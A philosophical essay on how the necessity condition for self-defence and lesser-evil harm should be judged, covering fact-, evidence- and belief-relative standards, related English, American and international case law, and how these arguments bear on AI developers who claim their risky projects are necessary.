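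Muñoz and Spencer argue in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’* that we should give up the strongly intuitive idea that objective requirements should take priority whenever we know what they are. The darts case shows why this idea is doubtful. Defender knows one thing the factual standard requires, which is not to break Attacker's arm, but he would be reckless to comply.

### Would a conscientious person knowingly do wrong?

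In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Zimmerman uses Jill's choice to argue that moral obligation itself depends on evidence. On his Prospective View, people ought to do whatever has the greatest expectable value, given the probabilities their evidence supports. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes this as the morally most reasonable option for the agent to choose.

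Zimmerman argues from what a morally conscientious person would do. He holds that when such a person wonders what she ought to do, she is asking about her moral obligation, and that she would never deliberately do what she believed to be wrong. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would prescribe drug B. But if she were obliged to prescribe whichever drug is in fact best, she would know that prescribing B was wrong. He concludes that she has no such obligation. By the same reasoning, a conscientious defender would break Attacker's arm, so doing so can't be wrong.

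One could say instead that Jill subjectively ought to prescribe drug B but objectively ought to prescribe the drug that will cure John completely. Zimmerman rejects this compromise because it gives Jill two answers when she wanted to know what to do.

Peter Graham, who defends the factual view of wrongness, also thinks that Jill should choose B. He denies Zimmerman's claim that conscientious people never knowingly do wrong. In *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness*, he argues that conscientious people care about how wrong an act is, not just whether it is wrong. Killing John would be a far more serious wrong than failing to cure him completely, so a conscientious doctor knowingly commits a small wrong to avoid risking a terrible one.

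We can apply this to the darts by measuring each wrong by how much harm Defender does beyond the minimum possible. Breaking Attacker's arm is certain to be a wrong of 5 units. Firing either dart has an even chance of being a wrong of 100 units, so its expected wrongness is 50. A conscientious defender who wants to minimise expected wrongdoing will break her arm. Graham can therefore agree with Zimmerman that Defender should choose to break Attacker's arm, while still saying that breaking it is wrong.

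This is a strong reply, because Zimmerman's claim about conscientious people is doubtful on other grounds. Smith points out that Zimmerman allows such people to risk doing wrong. Suppose Jill's evidence gives a 0.99998 chance that the factual view of obligation is correct, and so that prescribing B is wrong. She should still prescribe B. It is hard to see why she should have to refuse if the chance rises to 1. *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman’s Ignorance and Moral Obligation* attacks the same claim with cases of uncertainty about morality itself, and argues that a conscientious person can rationally choose an option guaranteed to be wrong.

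Smith also argues that Zimmerman's reasoning would undermine Zimmerman's own view that we ought to maximise expectable value. Harry is a doctor treating Renee, who has a moderately serious tremor. He can do nothing or try one of two treatments, but he has no idea how likely the various outcomes are. At worst, she loses the use of her right foot if he does nothing, her left hand under one treatment and her right hand under the other. A senior colleague reliably tells him that doing nothing does not maximise expectable value. Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor would do nothing anyway, to avoid the risk of costing Renee a hand. If conscientious people never knowingly do wrong, then Harry would have no obligation to maximise expectable value. We would have to replace Zimmerman's view with a rule such as minimising the worst possible loss, and the same argument might then apply to that rule.

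One possible answer is that expectable value depends on whose evidence we use. The colleague knows the probabilities and can tell which treatment is better than doing nothing, but Harry can't, so he is like Defender with the two darts. Doing nothing might then be the best option on Harry's evidence even if it isn't on the colleague's. This answer is less convincing if Harry's evidence doesn't support any probabilities at all, because he then can't calculate an expectable value. Lazar's definition is more flexible because it depends on what a reasonable agent would judge, and a reasonable agent with no probabilities might well try to avoid the worst outcome.

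If prescribing B is morally wrong, Graham needs to explain what we mean when we say that Jill ought to do it. He says this "ought" is practical, not moral. It concerns how to pursue her goals, and the devil could use it too in deciding that he ought to cause a plague instead of an earthquake. Smith objects that Jill ought to prescribe B even if she doesn't care about acting morally. Graham later said that the relevant goals are those of a morally conscientious person, whether or not Jill has them. Smith replies that an "ought" based on moral goals is a moral "ought". She accepts the two answers that Zimmerman wanted to avoid. In her view, a moral theory needs both an account of which acts are objectively right and a set of moral guides for people who can't tell which acts those are.

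We can decide how to judge necessity without settling this whole dispute. The necessity condition is supposed to limit the harm that people may do. If we judge it by the facts, Defender has to break it knowingly in order to act well, and he could try to comply only by risking Attacker's life. That would be a strange limit, so even someone who accepts Graham's account of wrongness has a good reason to judge necessity by the evidence. Whether Attacker can complain about her broken arm is a separate question.

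The factual standard still has a role. Parfit calls objective rightness a moral theory's ideal, but he thinks it has little practical importance, because we can aim at the truth only by following what we have reason to believe. For example, on some theories, Hitler's parents acted wrongly in the objective sense when they had a child. Parfit says this means only that having the child would have been wrong if they had known the consequences. They couldn't have known, so we ordinarily ignore such claims.

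### When someone else might step in

Defender may also not know what other people will do. *Necessity and Other-Defence* asks whether one person's use of force is necessary if someone else could stop the same attack less harmfully. Suppose X can stop an attacker by inflicting either five or ten units of harm, while Y can do it by inflicting three. If we consider each person's options separately, X may inflict five units. But if the necessity condition is meant to spare the attacker avoidable harm, only Y's three units are necessary, and X should leave the defence to Y.

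The paper defends the second approach with a variation on a case of McMahan's. A careful driver loses control of her car in a freak accident and is about to hit a pedestrian, who can save himself only by blowing up the car and killing her. But a rescuer will press a button that raises spikes in the road and bursts the tyres, injuring the driver but not killing her. If the pedestrian knows this, it would be wrong for him to kill her. Defensive force is meant to prevent harm, not to punish, so it shouldn't matter who uses it.

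In a real emergency, the pedestrian may not know whether anyone will help. If the rescuer is about to act, killing the driver is unnecessary by the facts, but it may be permissible by the evidence if the pedestrian can't know that she will. The paper accepts both verdicts and proposes that how much he must rely on her depends on how serious the threat to him is and how much harm he would do by defending himself. He has an especially strong reason to take some extra risk and wait if defending himself would harm innocent bystanders.

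Lazar's comparison of risks offers one way to work this out. Suppose again that the culpable attacker's death counts as 30 units, and that Defender is certain to survive if he kills her. A rescuer might stop her with only a minor injury, which counts as 1. Waiting is then better if the rescuer is more than about 71 per cent likely to save Defender. If the rescuer is 90 per cent likely to succeed, killing the attacker reduces Defender's risk of death by only 0.1, which counts as 10 units, while the additional expected harm to her counts as about 29. Some people will find it too demanding to make Defender accept a one-in-ten chance of death for the sake of someone who is trying to murder him. They could give more weight to his life or less to the attacker's, which would raise the threshold.

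Defender may also be able to reduce his uncertainty. *Necessity and Other-Defence* argues that people may have a duty to persuade others to act if this would avoid serious harm without an unreasonable burden. For example, country A might be able to stop an aggressive state only by a military attack that would kill many civilians, while country B could stop it by diplomatic pressure. If A could persuade B to apply that pressure, the attack may be unnecessary even though A has no other effective option. Similarly, an AI company that says it must build a dangerous system because nobody more careful will act needs to consider whether it could persuade others to act.

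This extension of the necessity condition covers only different ways of averting the same threat. Suppose a rescuer can save one victim by killing a villain or save a different victim by breaking another villain's finger, but can't do both. Kieran Oberman thinks necessity requires the less violent rescue, since either would save a life. *Necessity and Other-Defence* argues instead that the rescuer may toss a coin, because each victim has a separate claim to a chance of survival.

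Another problem arises when two people need to act together but can't communicate. In an example from *What We Together Do*, two rescuers each choose between three actions. They will save nine people if both choose A, ten if both choose B and ten if both choose C. If their choices don't match, they will save nobody. Parfit thinks that both should choose A, because it is the only option that stands out and each can expect the other to notice this. Judged by the evidence, they act correctly in choosing A even though they could have saved one more person by both choosing B, because neither had good enough reason to expect the other to choose B.

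### What counts as reasonable and available

Lazar says a full theory would have to explain what makes an agent reasonable and when evidence is available to him. He leaves both questions open, but whether a harm was necessary can depend on the answers.

A reasonable agent has to judge how much extra protection justifies how much extra harm, and Lazar gives no formula for this. When disarming Attacker had a 0.5 chance of success and shooting her had a 0.9 chance, shooting was necessary because her death counted as 30 units of harm. If it counted as 60, shooting would be unnecessary, because it would do 59 more units of harm than disarming her for a benefit worth 40. Two people could agree about all the probabilities and still disagree about whether Defender may shoot. They might also infer different probabilities from the same evidence. *Necessity and Other-Defence* acknowledges that evidence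 can mean different things to people with different beliefs, and leaves open whether "evidence-relative" is the best term for the standard.

Availability is a question about both options and evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that an expert karate chop is not a real option for someone who doesn't know karate, even if he is physically capable of the movement. It adds that an escape through a hidden trapdoor doesn't count either if the victim has no evidence of the trapdoor. But people often have evidence that they haven't noticed or looked for. Lazar makes the hidden button an easy case by stipulating that nobody could expect Defender to know about it. Suppose instead that the colleague who installed the barrier had emailed him about it that morning, and he hadn't opened the email. Then he needed to shoot if only what he had read counts as available, but not if the unopened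 email counts too.

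## Standards that look to the agent's beliefs, and what the law asks

Defender sincerely believed that he had to shoot, whether or not the unopened email counts as part of his evidence. Under the belief-relative standard, we judge him as if his beliefs were true, however he formed them, so his belief is enough to meet the necessity requirement.

Judging people by their own beliefs has appeal as a test of blame, which Parfit thought depends mainly on what the agent believed. But people can also be to blame for what they believe. If a man wants an excuse to attack his neighbour and talks himself into thinking the neighbour is dangerous, he is still to blame even if his belief is sincere.

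Few philosophers accept the standard as a test of what people may do. Suppose a man reads that the nurses at a local clinic are poisoning children and that the police are protecting them. He believes this without checking it, and he shoots and kills a nurse. If his beliefs were true, nothing milder would have saved the children, so the killing was necessary by the standard. People may disagree about how much to blame him, but hardly anyone would say he was permitted to kill her. If he were, her protection against being shot would depend on how gullible he was.

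The standard also doesn't help a person who is trying to decide what to do. Someone who wonders whether he has to shoot wants to know whether his beliefs are right, not what they are.

Beliefs could still matter in a weaker way. Perhaps force is justified only if the person using it believes it is necessary, even though that belief alone doesn't justify it.

### Right by accident

Steinhoff supports the weaker claim with the full version of his case of Jill and Earl. Jill (not the doctor with the three drugs) has always wanted to murder Earl because she dislikes his nose. She sees him in a restaurant and shoots him dead. She does not know that he is about to murder an innocent business rival, and we assume for now that nothing else would have stopped him. Judged by the facts, then, the shooting is necessary and proportionate. Steinhoff finds it bizarre to call the shooting justified defence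 of the rival, since as far as Jill knows, she is committing murder.

Most Western legal systems agree with him. Under what lawyers in the English-speaking world call the Dadson principle, force is justified only if the person using it knows or believes that the justifying circumstances exist. The principle is named after a constable who shot and wounded an escaping wood thief in 1850. At the time, constables could legally shoot fleeing felons, and the thief's earlier convictions made him a felon. But Dadson didn't know about them, so the court upheld his conviction for the shooting.

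Some legal scholars who judge by the facts, such as Paul Robinson, reply that Jill's act was justified but that we could still convict her of attempted murder. Steinhoff asks what she did wrong on this view. If it is morally forbidden to take the risk she took of killing an innocent person, her act was forbidden after all. If it isn't, it is unclear what makes her culpable. Her belief that she was doing wrong isn't enough to explain it, because many ideologically motivated killers think they are obliged to kill, and on that explanation they would not be culpable.

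A defender of the factual view can reply that we can judge a person by what her act reveals about her without finding fault with the act, as Thomson does with Alfred and the supposed poison. This is harder to accept about Jill than about Alfred, mostly because Jill kills someone, but the two cases have the same structure. Steinhoff admits that his argument here depends heavily on intuition, and he relies more on a different one.

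### Justified true belief

Steinhoff's own standard is mixed. To be justified, a defender must have a justified belief that the conditions for using force are met, and the belief must be true. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A morality that cares about the rights of innocent people can't leave it to blind luck whether others violate them.
2. It must therefore require people to take reasonable precautions against violating them.
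3. Taking reasonable precautions involves having a justified belief that force is called for.
4. But someone who attacks a harmless person on the basis of a reasonable belief still violates that person's rights, and so acts unjustifiably unless he is preventing a much greater evil.
5. So the belief must be true as well as justified.

Steinhoff calls this a knowledge requirement and uses it to explain why the necessity condition can't be purely factual. If people ought to know that the conditions are met, and "ought" implies "can", then people must be able to know about those conditions. Jill could not have known exactly how to hit a bullet in mid-air, so her failure to do it can't count against her.

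Steinhoff's necessity condition depends on what a reasonable person in the defender's situation would think. The defender must choose one of the mildest means that promise a safe, immediate and conclusive defence or, if there are none, one of the mildest that promise the best results available. He may, but need not, take a greater risk to spare the attacker. This is more permissive than Lazar's definition. If shooting Attacker gives Defender a 0.9 chance of survival and disarming her gives him 0.85, shooting is unnecessary on Lazar's definition, but Steinhoff's condition seems to allow it. In his 2015 paper, Steinhoff happily calls his condition "very harsh on aggressors". He thinks its purpose is to protect innocent people from defenders' mistakes, not to spare the guilty.

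Steinhoff complained that people could meet the factual standard only by extraordinary luck. His own standard requires true beliefs, so it is open to the same complaint. He replies that there must really be an attack, but that the defender's choice of means need only be one a reasonable person would make. The man who has never heard of the hidden button meets this standard, because he really is under attack and no reasonable person in his place would have pressed it. The man who shoots an actor holding an unloaded gun does not, however convincing the performance, and Steinhoff accepts this. He says that reasonable people sometimes make mistakes, and that a reasonable morality need not guarantee them success as long as it doesn't guarantee their failure.

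This is a good reply for ordinary self-defence, since people with strong reasons to think someone is attacking them are usually right. It also brings Steinhoff surprisingly close to McMahan, who in 2005 insisted on the facts mainly when the question was whether there was a threat.

The truth requirement still has a drawback. If one careful person shoots a murderer and another, equally careful, shoots an actor, only the first is justified. The argument from precautions can't explain this difference, because both took the same precautions, so the fourth premise has to. But that premise may rule out too much self-defence. Steinhoff holds that innocent aggressors, unlike culpable ones, lose their rights only against necessary force. Suppose a hidden button would have stopped Thomson's drugged driver without hurting him. If the facts determine whether killing him violated his rights, then it did,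 and the killing was unjustified even though nobody could have known about the button. Some unknown harmless method nearly always exists, so killing innocent aggressors would almost never be justified as self-defence. Steinhoff could avoid this by saying that what an innocent aggressor forfeits also depends on what the defender could know. But then one person's rights would depend on another person's knowledge, which the fourth premise seemed to exclude.

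The standard is also hard to apply to dangers that are merely probable. Suppose a company builds a risky system because it justifiably believes there is a one-in-ten chance of a pandemic that only that system could stop, and no pandemic comes. The company believed only that a pandemic might happen, so the fact that none came doesn't settle whether its belief was true. To judge whether one in ten was the right number, we would need objective probabilities, which Steinhoff says he can't make sense of. He holds that plausible lesser-evil justifications are mixed too, so he would need to say what has to be true in a case like this.

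### Honest belief and reasonable belief

English criminal courts come closest to the belief-relative standard. In *R v Williams (Gladstone)*, Williams punched a man he saw dragging a youth along the street and hitting him. The man had in fact seen the youth rob a woman and was trying to detain him. The Court of Appeal quashed Williams's conviction. Lord Lane said a defendant may rely on a genuine mistake even if it was unreasonable.

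Parliament put this rule into section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*. A jury may treat the unreasonableness of a belief as evidence that the defendant didn't hold it, but if he did hold it, he may rely on it. He may not rely on a mistaken belief that he formed because he chose to get drunk or take drugs.

Even this rule depends only partly on the defendant's beliefs. Lloyd-Jones and Stephens (2023) explain in *R (on the application of Officer W80) v Director General* that the defendant's beliefs determine the circumstances in which his response is judged, but the test of whether it was reasonable in those circumstances is objective. A man who kills over an insult therefore has no defence just because he thinks insults deserve death, although he may have one if he was mistaken about the facts.

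The Supreme Court's judgment concerned a shooting that led to different outcomes under different tests. In December 2015, armed police moved in on a car parked near a London court because they had intelligence that the men inside planned to free two prisoners at gunpoint. An officer known as W80 opened the passenger door, thought that Jermaine Baker was reaching for a gun, and shot him dead. Baker's bag contained no gun, though there was an imitation one in the back of the car. Prosecutors brought no charges, but the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which oversees complaints against the police in England and Wales, ordered disciplinary proceedings on the ground that W80's belief was honest but unreasonable. The court held that the IOPC had applied the right test.

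Lloyd-Jones and Stephens relied on *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), in which the House of Lords considered three possible rules for civil claims. A defendant might have to show an honest belief that he was under attack, an honest and reasonable belief, or a real and imminent risk of attack. The Lords kept the honest-belief rule for criminal trials but required a reasonable belief in civil claims. Lord Scott explained that criminal courts decide whom to punish, and people generally should not be punished for honest mistakes. Civil courts have to balance one person's rights against another's, and he thought it "wholly unacceptable" for an unreasonable mistake to cancel someone else's right not to be attacked.

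*Self-Defense Without Imminence* (Allhoff, 2019) uses state statutes to show that most American states require reasonable belief in criminal trials too. The best-known case is Bernhard Goetz's. In December 1984, one or two of a group of four young men approached Goetz on the New York subway, and one asked him for five dollars. None of them showed a weapon. Goetz shot all four. He then checked on them, told one that he seemed to be all right and "here's another", and fired again, severing the man's spinal cord. Goetz told police that he had been sure none of them had a gun but was afraid of being "maimed".

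The New York statute allows deadly force only if a person "reasonably believes" it is necessary. Two lower courts held that Goetz's beliefs only had to be reasonable to him, and dismissed the main charges. In *People v Goetz*, Chief Judge Wachtler (1986) reinstated them. Wachtler traced the reasonableness requirement to an 1829 statute and found that New York had always required a defender to have reasonable grounds, but never to be correct. In *People v Damanski*, a later New York case, a defendant again argued that the test was subjective, and the judges again rejected the argument.

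When lawyers call such a test "objective", they usually mean that somebody other than the defendant judges whether his beliefs were reasonable, not that the facts decide. That makes the test close to the evidence-relative standard. An objective test doesn't guarantee a strict result. A criminal jury acquitted Goetz of the shootings in 1987 and convicted him only of illegally possessing a gun, though a civil jury later awarded the paralysed man 43 million dollars.

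### The Model Penal Code

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for state legislatures, offers a compromise. Under section 3.04, a person may use force if he believes, even unreasonably, that it is immediately necessary to protect himself against unlawful force. But under section 3.09, a person who formed that belief recklessly or negligently loses the defence to any crime for which that degree of fault is enough. If Defender negligently mistakes a harmless visitor for a murderer and kills him, he is not guilty of murder but may be guilty of negligent homicide. If he consciously ignored a serious risk that he was mistaken, he may be guilty of manslaughter.

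This fits the punishment to the fault. It also avoids a problem with the other rules, under which a small difference in how reasonable a belief was can decide between a murder conviction and an acquittal. The Code also treats someone as negligent only for a "gross deviation" from reasonable care.

Legislatures have not always kept the compromise intact. Hawaii State Legislature's *Provisions generally applicable to justification* includes the Code's rule about reckless and negligent beliefs. But according to the *Commentary on §703-310*, the legislature also replaced the draft's subjective standard with a "reasonable man" standard. If an unreasonable belief already gives no defence, the rule has little left to withdraw. The commentary warns that the rule may not reflect what the legislature wanted.

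Section 3.02 of the Code deals with choices between evils, which makes it more relevant than self-defence to people who endanger bystanders. The actor must believe that his conduct is necessary to avoid some harm. That harm must also be greater than the one the law he breaks is meant to prevent, whatever he believes about their relative weight. He may again lose the defence to crimes of recklessness or negligence if he was at fault in judging the necessity or in creating the emergency. The Code thus distinguishes sincere mistakes about what will happen from sincere mistakes about how much it matters. Uniacke (2023), in *In Defence of Necessity*, draws a similar line in moral theory. She argues that judgements of necessity are mainly predictions, whereas judgements of proportionality compare values. Someone who smashes a car window with an antique club to rescue overheating children has to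 predict whether a screwdriver would have worked, and also judge whether the children matter more than the club.

### Police operations and human rights

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits state agents to take life only when it is absolutely necessary. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered British soldiers' killing of three IRA members in Gibraltar. The soldiers believed the three were about to detonate a car bomb by remote control, but the suspects were unarmed and the car contained no bomb. The Court held that force can be justified if it rests on an honest belief that the agent has good reason to hold at the time, even if the belief turns out to be mistaken.

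The soldiers met this test, but the United Kingdom still lost. The operation's planners had let the suspects enter Gibraltar, had passed on their suspicions to the soldiers as near certainties, and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. The Court therefore judged the organisation on its planning as well as on what its agents believed when they fired.

London police shot Jean Charles de Menezes after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. In *Armani Da Silva v United Kingdom* (2016), his family argued that the English honest-belief test was too lenient. The Court disagreed, saying that the main question was whether the officers' belief was honest and genuine, and that whether they had good reasons for it mattered mostly in answering that question. This reading brings the European test much closer to the English one than the words "good reason" suggest.

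### Necessity between states

International law is stricter. Under Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may plead necessity only if breaking an obligation was the "only way" to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The state must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, and it can't use the plea if it helped cause the situation. The Commission's commentary adds that the plea fails if another lawful course was available, even a more expensive or less convenient one.

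The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of this rule in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997). Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube but stopped work in 1989 because it feared for its drinking water and wildlife. The Court accepted that these were essential interests. But it held that fearing a possible peril was not enough, that Hungary was not the sole judge of whether the conditions were met, and that the dangers were still too uncertain in 1989. Hungary could also have protected its water in other ways, such as by treating it.

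In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the United States defended its attacks on Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf partly by claiming some discretion to judge what its security required. The Court replied that necessity in self-defence is a "strict and objective" requirement. One reason it doubted that destroying the platforms was necessary was that the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on them.

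The Court judged for itself whether the evidence was good enough, rather than deferring to the state or asking what an all-knowing observer would have seen, even though its rulings sound factual. Under the Commission's commentary, too, some uncertainty about the future doesn't defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. This law differs from the other standards in how much evidence it requires.

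### Do the reasons apply to powerful companies?

On Lord Scott's explanation, the English criminal rule concerns when a person should escape punishment for a mistake, so we can't infer from it when he may impose his mistakes on others. An AI developer who honestly thinks its work is necessary might have a claim to leniency on that basis, but not to permission to do the work.

Lack of time is another common reason for leniency. Under section 76, juries must take into account that a person in danger may not be able to "weigh to a nicety" how much force he needs. The British government gave a similar reason for changing the police discipline rules in 2026. According to the IOPC's *Policy on applying the amended use of force standard of professional behaviour* (2026), ministers wanted a test that reflected split-second decisions. Under the new wording, quoted in Weightmans' *Police misconduct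 and use of force*, officers use force only "when they honestly believe this to be necessary". A company that spends months planning and training a model has far more time to check its beliefs, which makes it more like the planners in *McCann* than the soldiers.

Courts are also less forgiving when the person harmed did nothing to create the danger. English judges accept an honest belief in self-defence. But in *R v Martin* (1989), the Court of Appeal held that a defendant must have had a reasonable belief if he pleads duress of circumstances, meaning that he broke the law to escape some other danger. In *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), which Uniacke discusses, two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. The jury accepted that they would otherwise have died before rescue came, but the court still rejected the claim that killing him was the lesser evil. The Model Penal Code lets courts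 convict someone who rightly defends himself against an attacker but recklessly or negligently endangers bystanders. The members of the public a developer endangers are in the same position as these bystanders.

International law is also strict because states are powerful, often have something to gain from calling an action necessary, and have no police force above them. If each state could decide for itself whether it met the conditions, the conditions would hardly restrain it. The same problem arises to some extent with a large company that has a commercial interest in its own estimates, though a company, unlike a state, answers to domestic regulators and courts. A company's beliefs are also harder to identify than a person's. The Model Penal Code allows a corporation to count as an "actor", but if the chief executive thinks a project is safe and half the safety team disagrees, it isn't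 obvious what the company honestly believes.

In the Danube case, Hungary tried to stop a project it considered dangerous and lost because it couldn't prove the danger. Hungary bore the burden of proof because it had promised to build the dams and wanted to depart from that duty. An AI developer has made no promise to build, but it does have a duty not to endanger other people, so the same reasoning would require the developer to prove the peril it claims to be averting.

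The best argument for leniency towards powerful actors comes from policing. Godwin and Fulford (2025), in *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor*, advised the government to return to the honest-belief test, partly because the stricter test seemed to discourage officers from volunteering for armed roles. An AI developer could similarly argue that a strict standard would drive out conscientious companies and leave the field to reckless ones. But the evidence from policing is thin. Police chiefs reported a loss of 583 armed officers, or 8.8 per cent, but they counted from April 2019, four years before the Supreme Court's ruling. Godwin and Fulford also call the causes complex. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), opponents of the change argued that misconduct hearings help the police learn from unreasonable errors and that the public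 would lose trust without them. The only burden a reasonable-belief test puts on people whose beliefs are reasonable is having to prove it. That may be a heavy burden for an officer who had a second to decide, but a company can record its evidence before it acts.

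## Whether a reasonable mistake about necessity still wrongs its victims

A company could record good evidence that it had to run a risk and still be mistaken. If people die as a result, the evidence might mean that the company did not wrong them, or only that we shouldn't blame it for doing so. Philosophers have argued about this mostly through two cases.

In one case, a homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from a nearby prison. The murderer's harmless identical twin, who knows nothing about the escape, rings her bell to ask for a phone after his car breaks down outside. She mistakes him for the murderer and attacks him. In the other case, a careful driver loses control of her car through bad luck and will kill a pedestrian unless he blows up the car with her in it.

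Neither woman is to blame, but they went wrong in different ways. The homeowner believes something false about the man on her doorstep. The driver had no false beliefs when she set out, since she knew there was a tiny chance that she would lose control and kill someone. A developer that wrongly judges its project to be necessary is like both of them, because it is mistaken about what it has to do and knowingly endangers people who threaten nobody.

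### Who should bear the cost of a gamble

McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, defends the responsibility account, which holds that a person is liable to defensive harm if she is morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if she isn't at fault. The driver chose to "set a couple of tons of steel rolling" for her own purposes, knowing the risk. Since either she or the pedestrian must now die, McMahan thinks it is fairer for her to die, because she chose to take that risk. The homeowner also took a risk, so the twin may kill her if nothing less will save him. A man blown down a well by the wind took no such risk, and McMahan, unlike Thomson, doesn't think he is liable.

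On this account, someone who acts on good evidence is still liable to defensive force if she turns out to be wrong, but her evidence earns her some consideration. If the twin could save himself by stepping aside, he would seem to wrong the homeowner by killing her. Fabre (2021), in *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force*, argues that an attacker's culpability affects how much his victim must bear to spare him. The twin should therefore presumably bear more to spare the homeowner than he would to spare a murderer.

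One objection is that everything we do carries some risk. Suppose a terrorist has secretly rigged a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb. McMahan says the caller isn't liable, because he had no reason to suspect any danger. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it was always possible that someone had rigged the phone, so the caller seems to differ from the driver only in degree. Burri (2020), in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, suggests distinguishing them by counting an activity as foreseeably risky if people may do it only when they observe certain duties of care. Drivers have to check their brakes and watch the road, while callers have no comparable duties. AI development would clearly count as risky on this test, but Burri thinks that even with the test, McMahan's account lacks a good rationale.

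Another objection is that imposing a tiny, permissible risk is too slight a reason for someone to lose her right to life. Underwood (2019), in *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, accepts that a small degree of responsibility can make a person liable to massive harm if every other way of distributing the harm is worse. Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, rejects this and holds that the driver is liable only to the harm she risked causing multiplied by her degree of responsibility. If she ran a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone, she is liable to at most a millionth of a death. The pedestrian would need a lesser-evil justification for any harm he does her beyond that.

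It also matters whether the person had to take the risk. Suppose the escaped murderer kills children, and the homeowner's evidence is that he has come for her child. On that evidence she is required, not just permitted, to defend the child, and it seems unfair to hold her liable for doing so. A developer that believes it has a duty to build AI before someone worse does could make the same complaint. But the homeowner did nothing to put herself in that position, whereas people choose to found AI companies, usually knowing about the risks.

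### Acting as if people had no rights

Jonathan Quong agrees with McMahan about the homeowner but not about the driver. Fabre quotes the definition at the centre of his moral status account. A person is liable for an act if three things are true:

1. On her evidence, the act is permissible only on the assumption that someone lacks a right people normally have.
2. That person does have the right.
3. The act threatens that right, or appears to.

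The homeowner meets all three conditions. Her evidence supports attacking the twin only because it suggests that he is a murderer who has lost his right not to be attacked, but he still has that right. The driver doesn't meet the first condition. Quong thinks we have no right that other people refrain from careful driving, so the driver assumed nothing false about the pedestrian's rights when she set out.

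David Clark's paper *"As If"* (2026) raises an objection to Quong's account that matters for AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark argues that the account wrongly exempts people from liability when they mistakenly believe they have a lesser-evil justification. Suppose the engineer in the trolley case kills the workman to save five people on the main track, who turn out to be realistic dummies. On Quong's account, the engineer isn't liable, because he never assumed that the workman lacked a right to life. He thought that saving five lives was important enough to override that right, and his only mistake was believing there were five lives to save.

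Developers who say that the danger they avert outweighs the danger they create are in the engineer's position. They can admit that every member of the public has a right not to be exposed to catastrophe. If their estimates are wrong, the moral status account treats them more leniently than the frightened homeowner, even though they had far more time to think and endangered far more people.

Clark also argues that people can become liable through mistakes about whether they are endangering anyone. Suppose a demolition crew searches a building carefully, misses a man asleep in the basement, and sets the charges. The crew makes no assumption about anybody's rights, because it thinks nobody is there. A developer that wrongly believes its system is harmless makes the same kind of mistake, so Quong's account seems to exempt both from liability.

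Quong can reply that his account doesn't leave the workman defenceless. He thinks people have a prerogative to give extra weight to their own lives, which sometimes permits them to harm a threatening person who isn't liable. But the engineer has this prerogative too, so neither man would have the better claim. A stranger who wanted to help the workman couldn't rely on it, because it covers only people's own lives and the lives of those close to them.

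Quong also can't easily say that the engineer was in effect treating the workman as if he had no rights. Quong holds that someone with a genuine lesser-evil justification isn't liable because he acts in spite of his victim's rights, and the mistaken engineer has the same attitude to those rights. Clark's objection therefore seems to succeed, and Clark concludes that the idea of treating someone "as if" he lacks rights fits Thomson's account, in which such assumptions don't matter, better than Quong's.

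### Whether evidence can take away a victim's rights

McMahan, Quong and Thomson all think the homeowner wrongs the twin. Van der Vossen (2016) denies this in *Uncertain Rights Against Defense*. On his evidence-relative view, the homeowner's good evidence that the twin was a murderer made the twin liable to her attack, although he had only rung her doorbell.

Van der Vossen starts from a case with the same structure as the two unmarked darts. Annie has three ways to stop Vince from blowing up at least a hundred people. One would kill Vince and five of them, another would kill only Vince, and the third would kill Vince and ninety-five of them. She can't tell the last two apart, so she should choose the first. Like Zimmerman, van der Vossen infers that what people ought to do depends on their evidence, and he concludes that the homeowner did nothing wrong. If she did nothing wrong, he argues,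 it is hard to see how she wronged the twin. If she didn't wrong him, she broke no duty to him, so the twin had no right that she not attack him.

This reasoning is doubtful, because the five people Annie kills keep their rights. Van der Vossen himself describes them as not liable. She may kill them because it is the only responsible way to save the others, so an act can be permissible even when its victims have rights against it. He could answer that attacking the twin saves nobody, so nothing outweighs the twin's right, and the homeowner may attack only because the twin has lost that right. But her permission could equally come from her reasonable belief that the twin had lost it.

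The view also has odd consequences. The twin is liable to the homeowner's attack, but because he knows that he is harmless, she is also liable to his counter-attack. Van der Vossen accepts this and calls it a tragedy. A passer-by who knows the truth may defend the twin, which makes the view less alarming in practice. More worryingly, a group of killers could keep their protection against defensive force by hiding the evidence of their crimes. Van der Vossen accepts this too, on the ground that people can gain rights by wrongdoing, as when a man inherits money from a woman he murdered. The comparison offers little reassurance, since many legal systems bar murderers from inheriting from their victims.

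Rivera-López and Venezia (2024), in *Against the Evidence-Relative View of Liability to Defensive Harm*, reply that liability depends on the facts. In their version of the case, a customer reaches for his phone and a woman justifiably concludes that he is about to kill her. They hold that he isn't liable, though they think his share of responsibility may depend on whether he knew how the gesture would look and whether he made it to scare her. But an innocent person's right not to be harmed exists to protect him, and it would protect him poorly if he could lose it because someone else misread what he did. This seems right, and even clearer for members of the public, who may have done nothing to attract a developer's attention.

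Strawser (2023), in *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution*, instead holds that a person who poses an unjust threat is liable only if she is violating the norms that apply to her given her own evidence. On this view, good evidence would protect a developer from liability altogether. Van der Vossen rejects such views because of an example from Quong. If someone gives soldiers convincing but false evidence that their neighbours are about to attack, and the soldiers attack first, the neighbours may surely defend themselves, even though the soldiers had good evidence.

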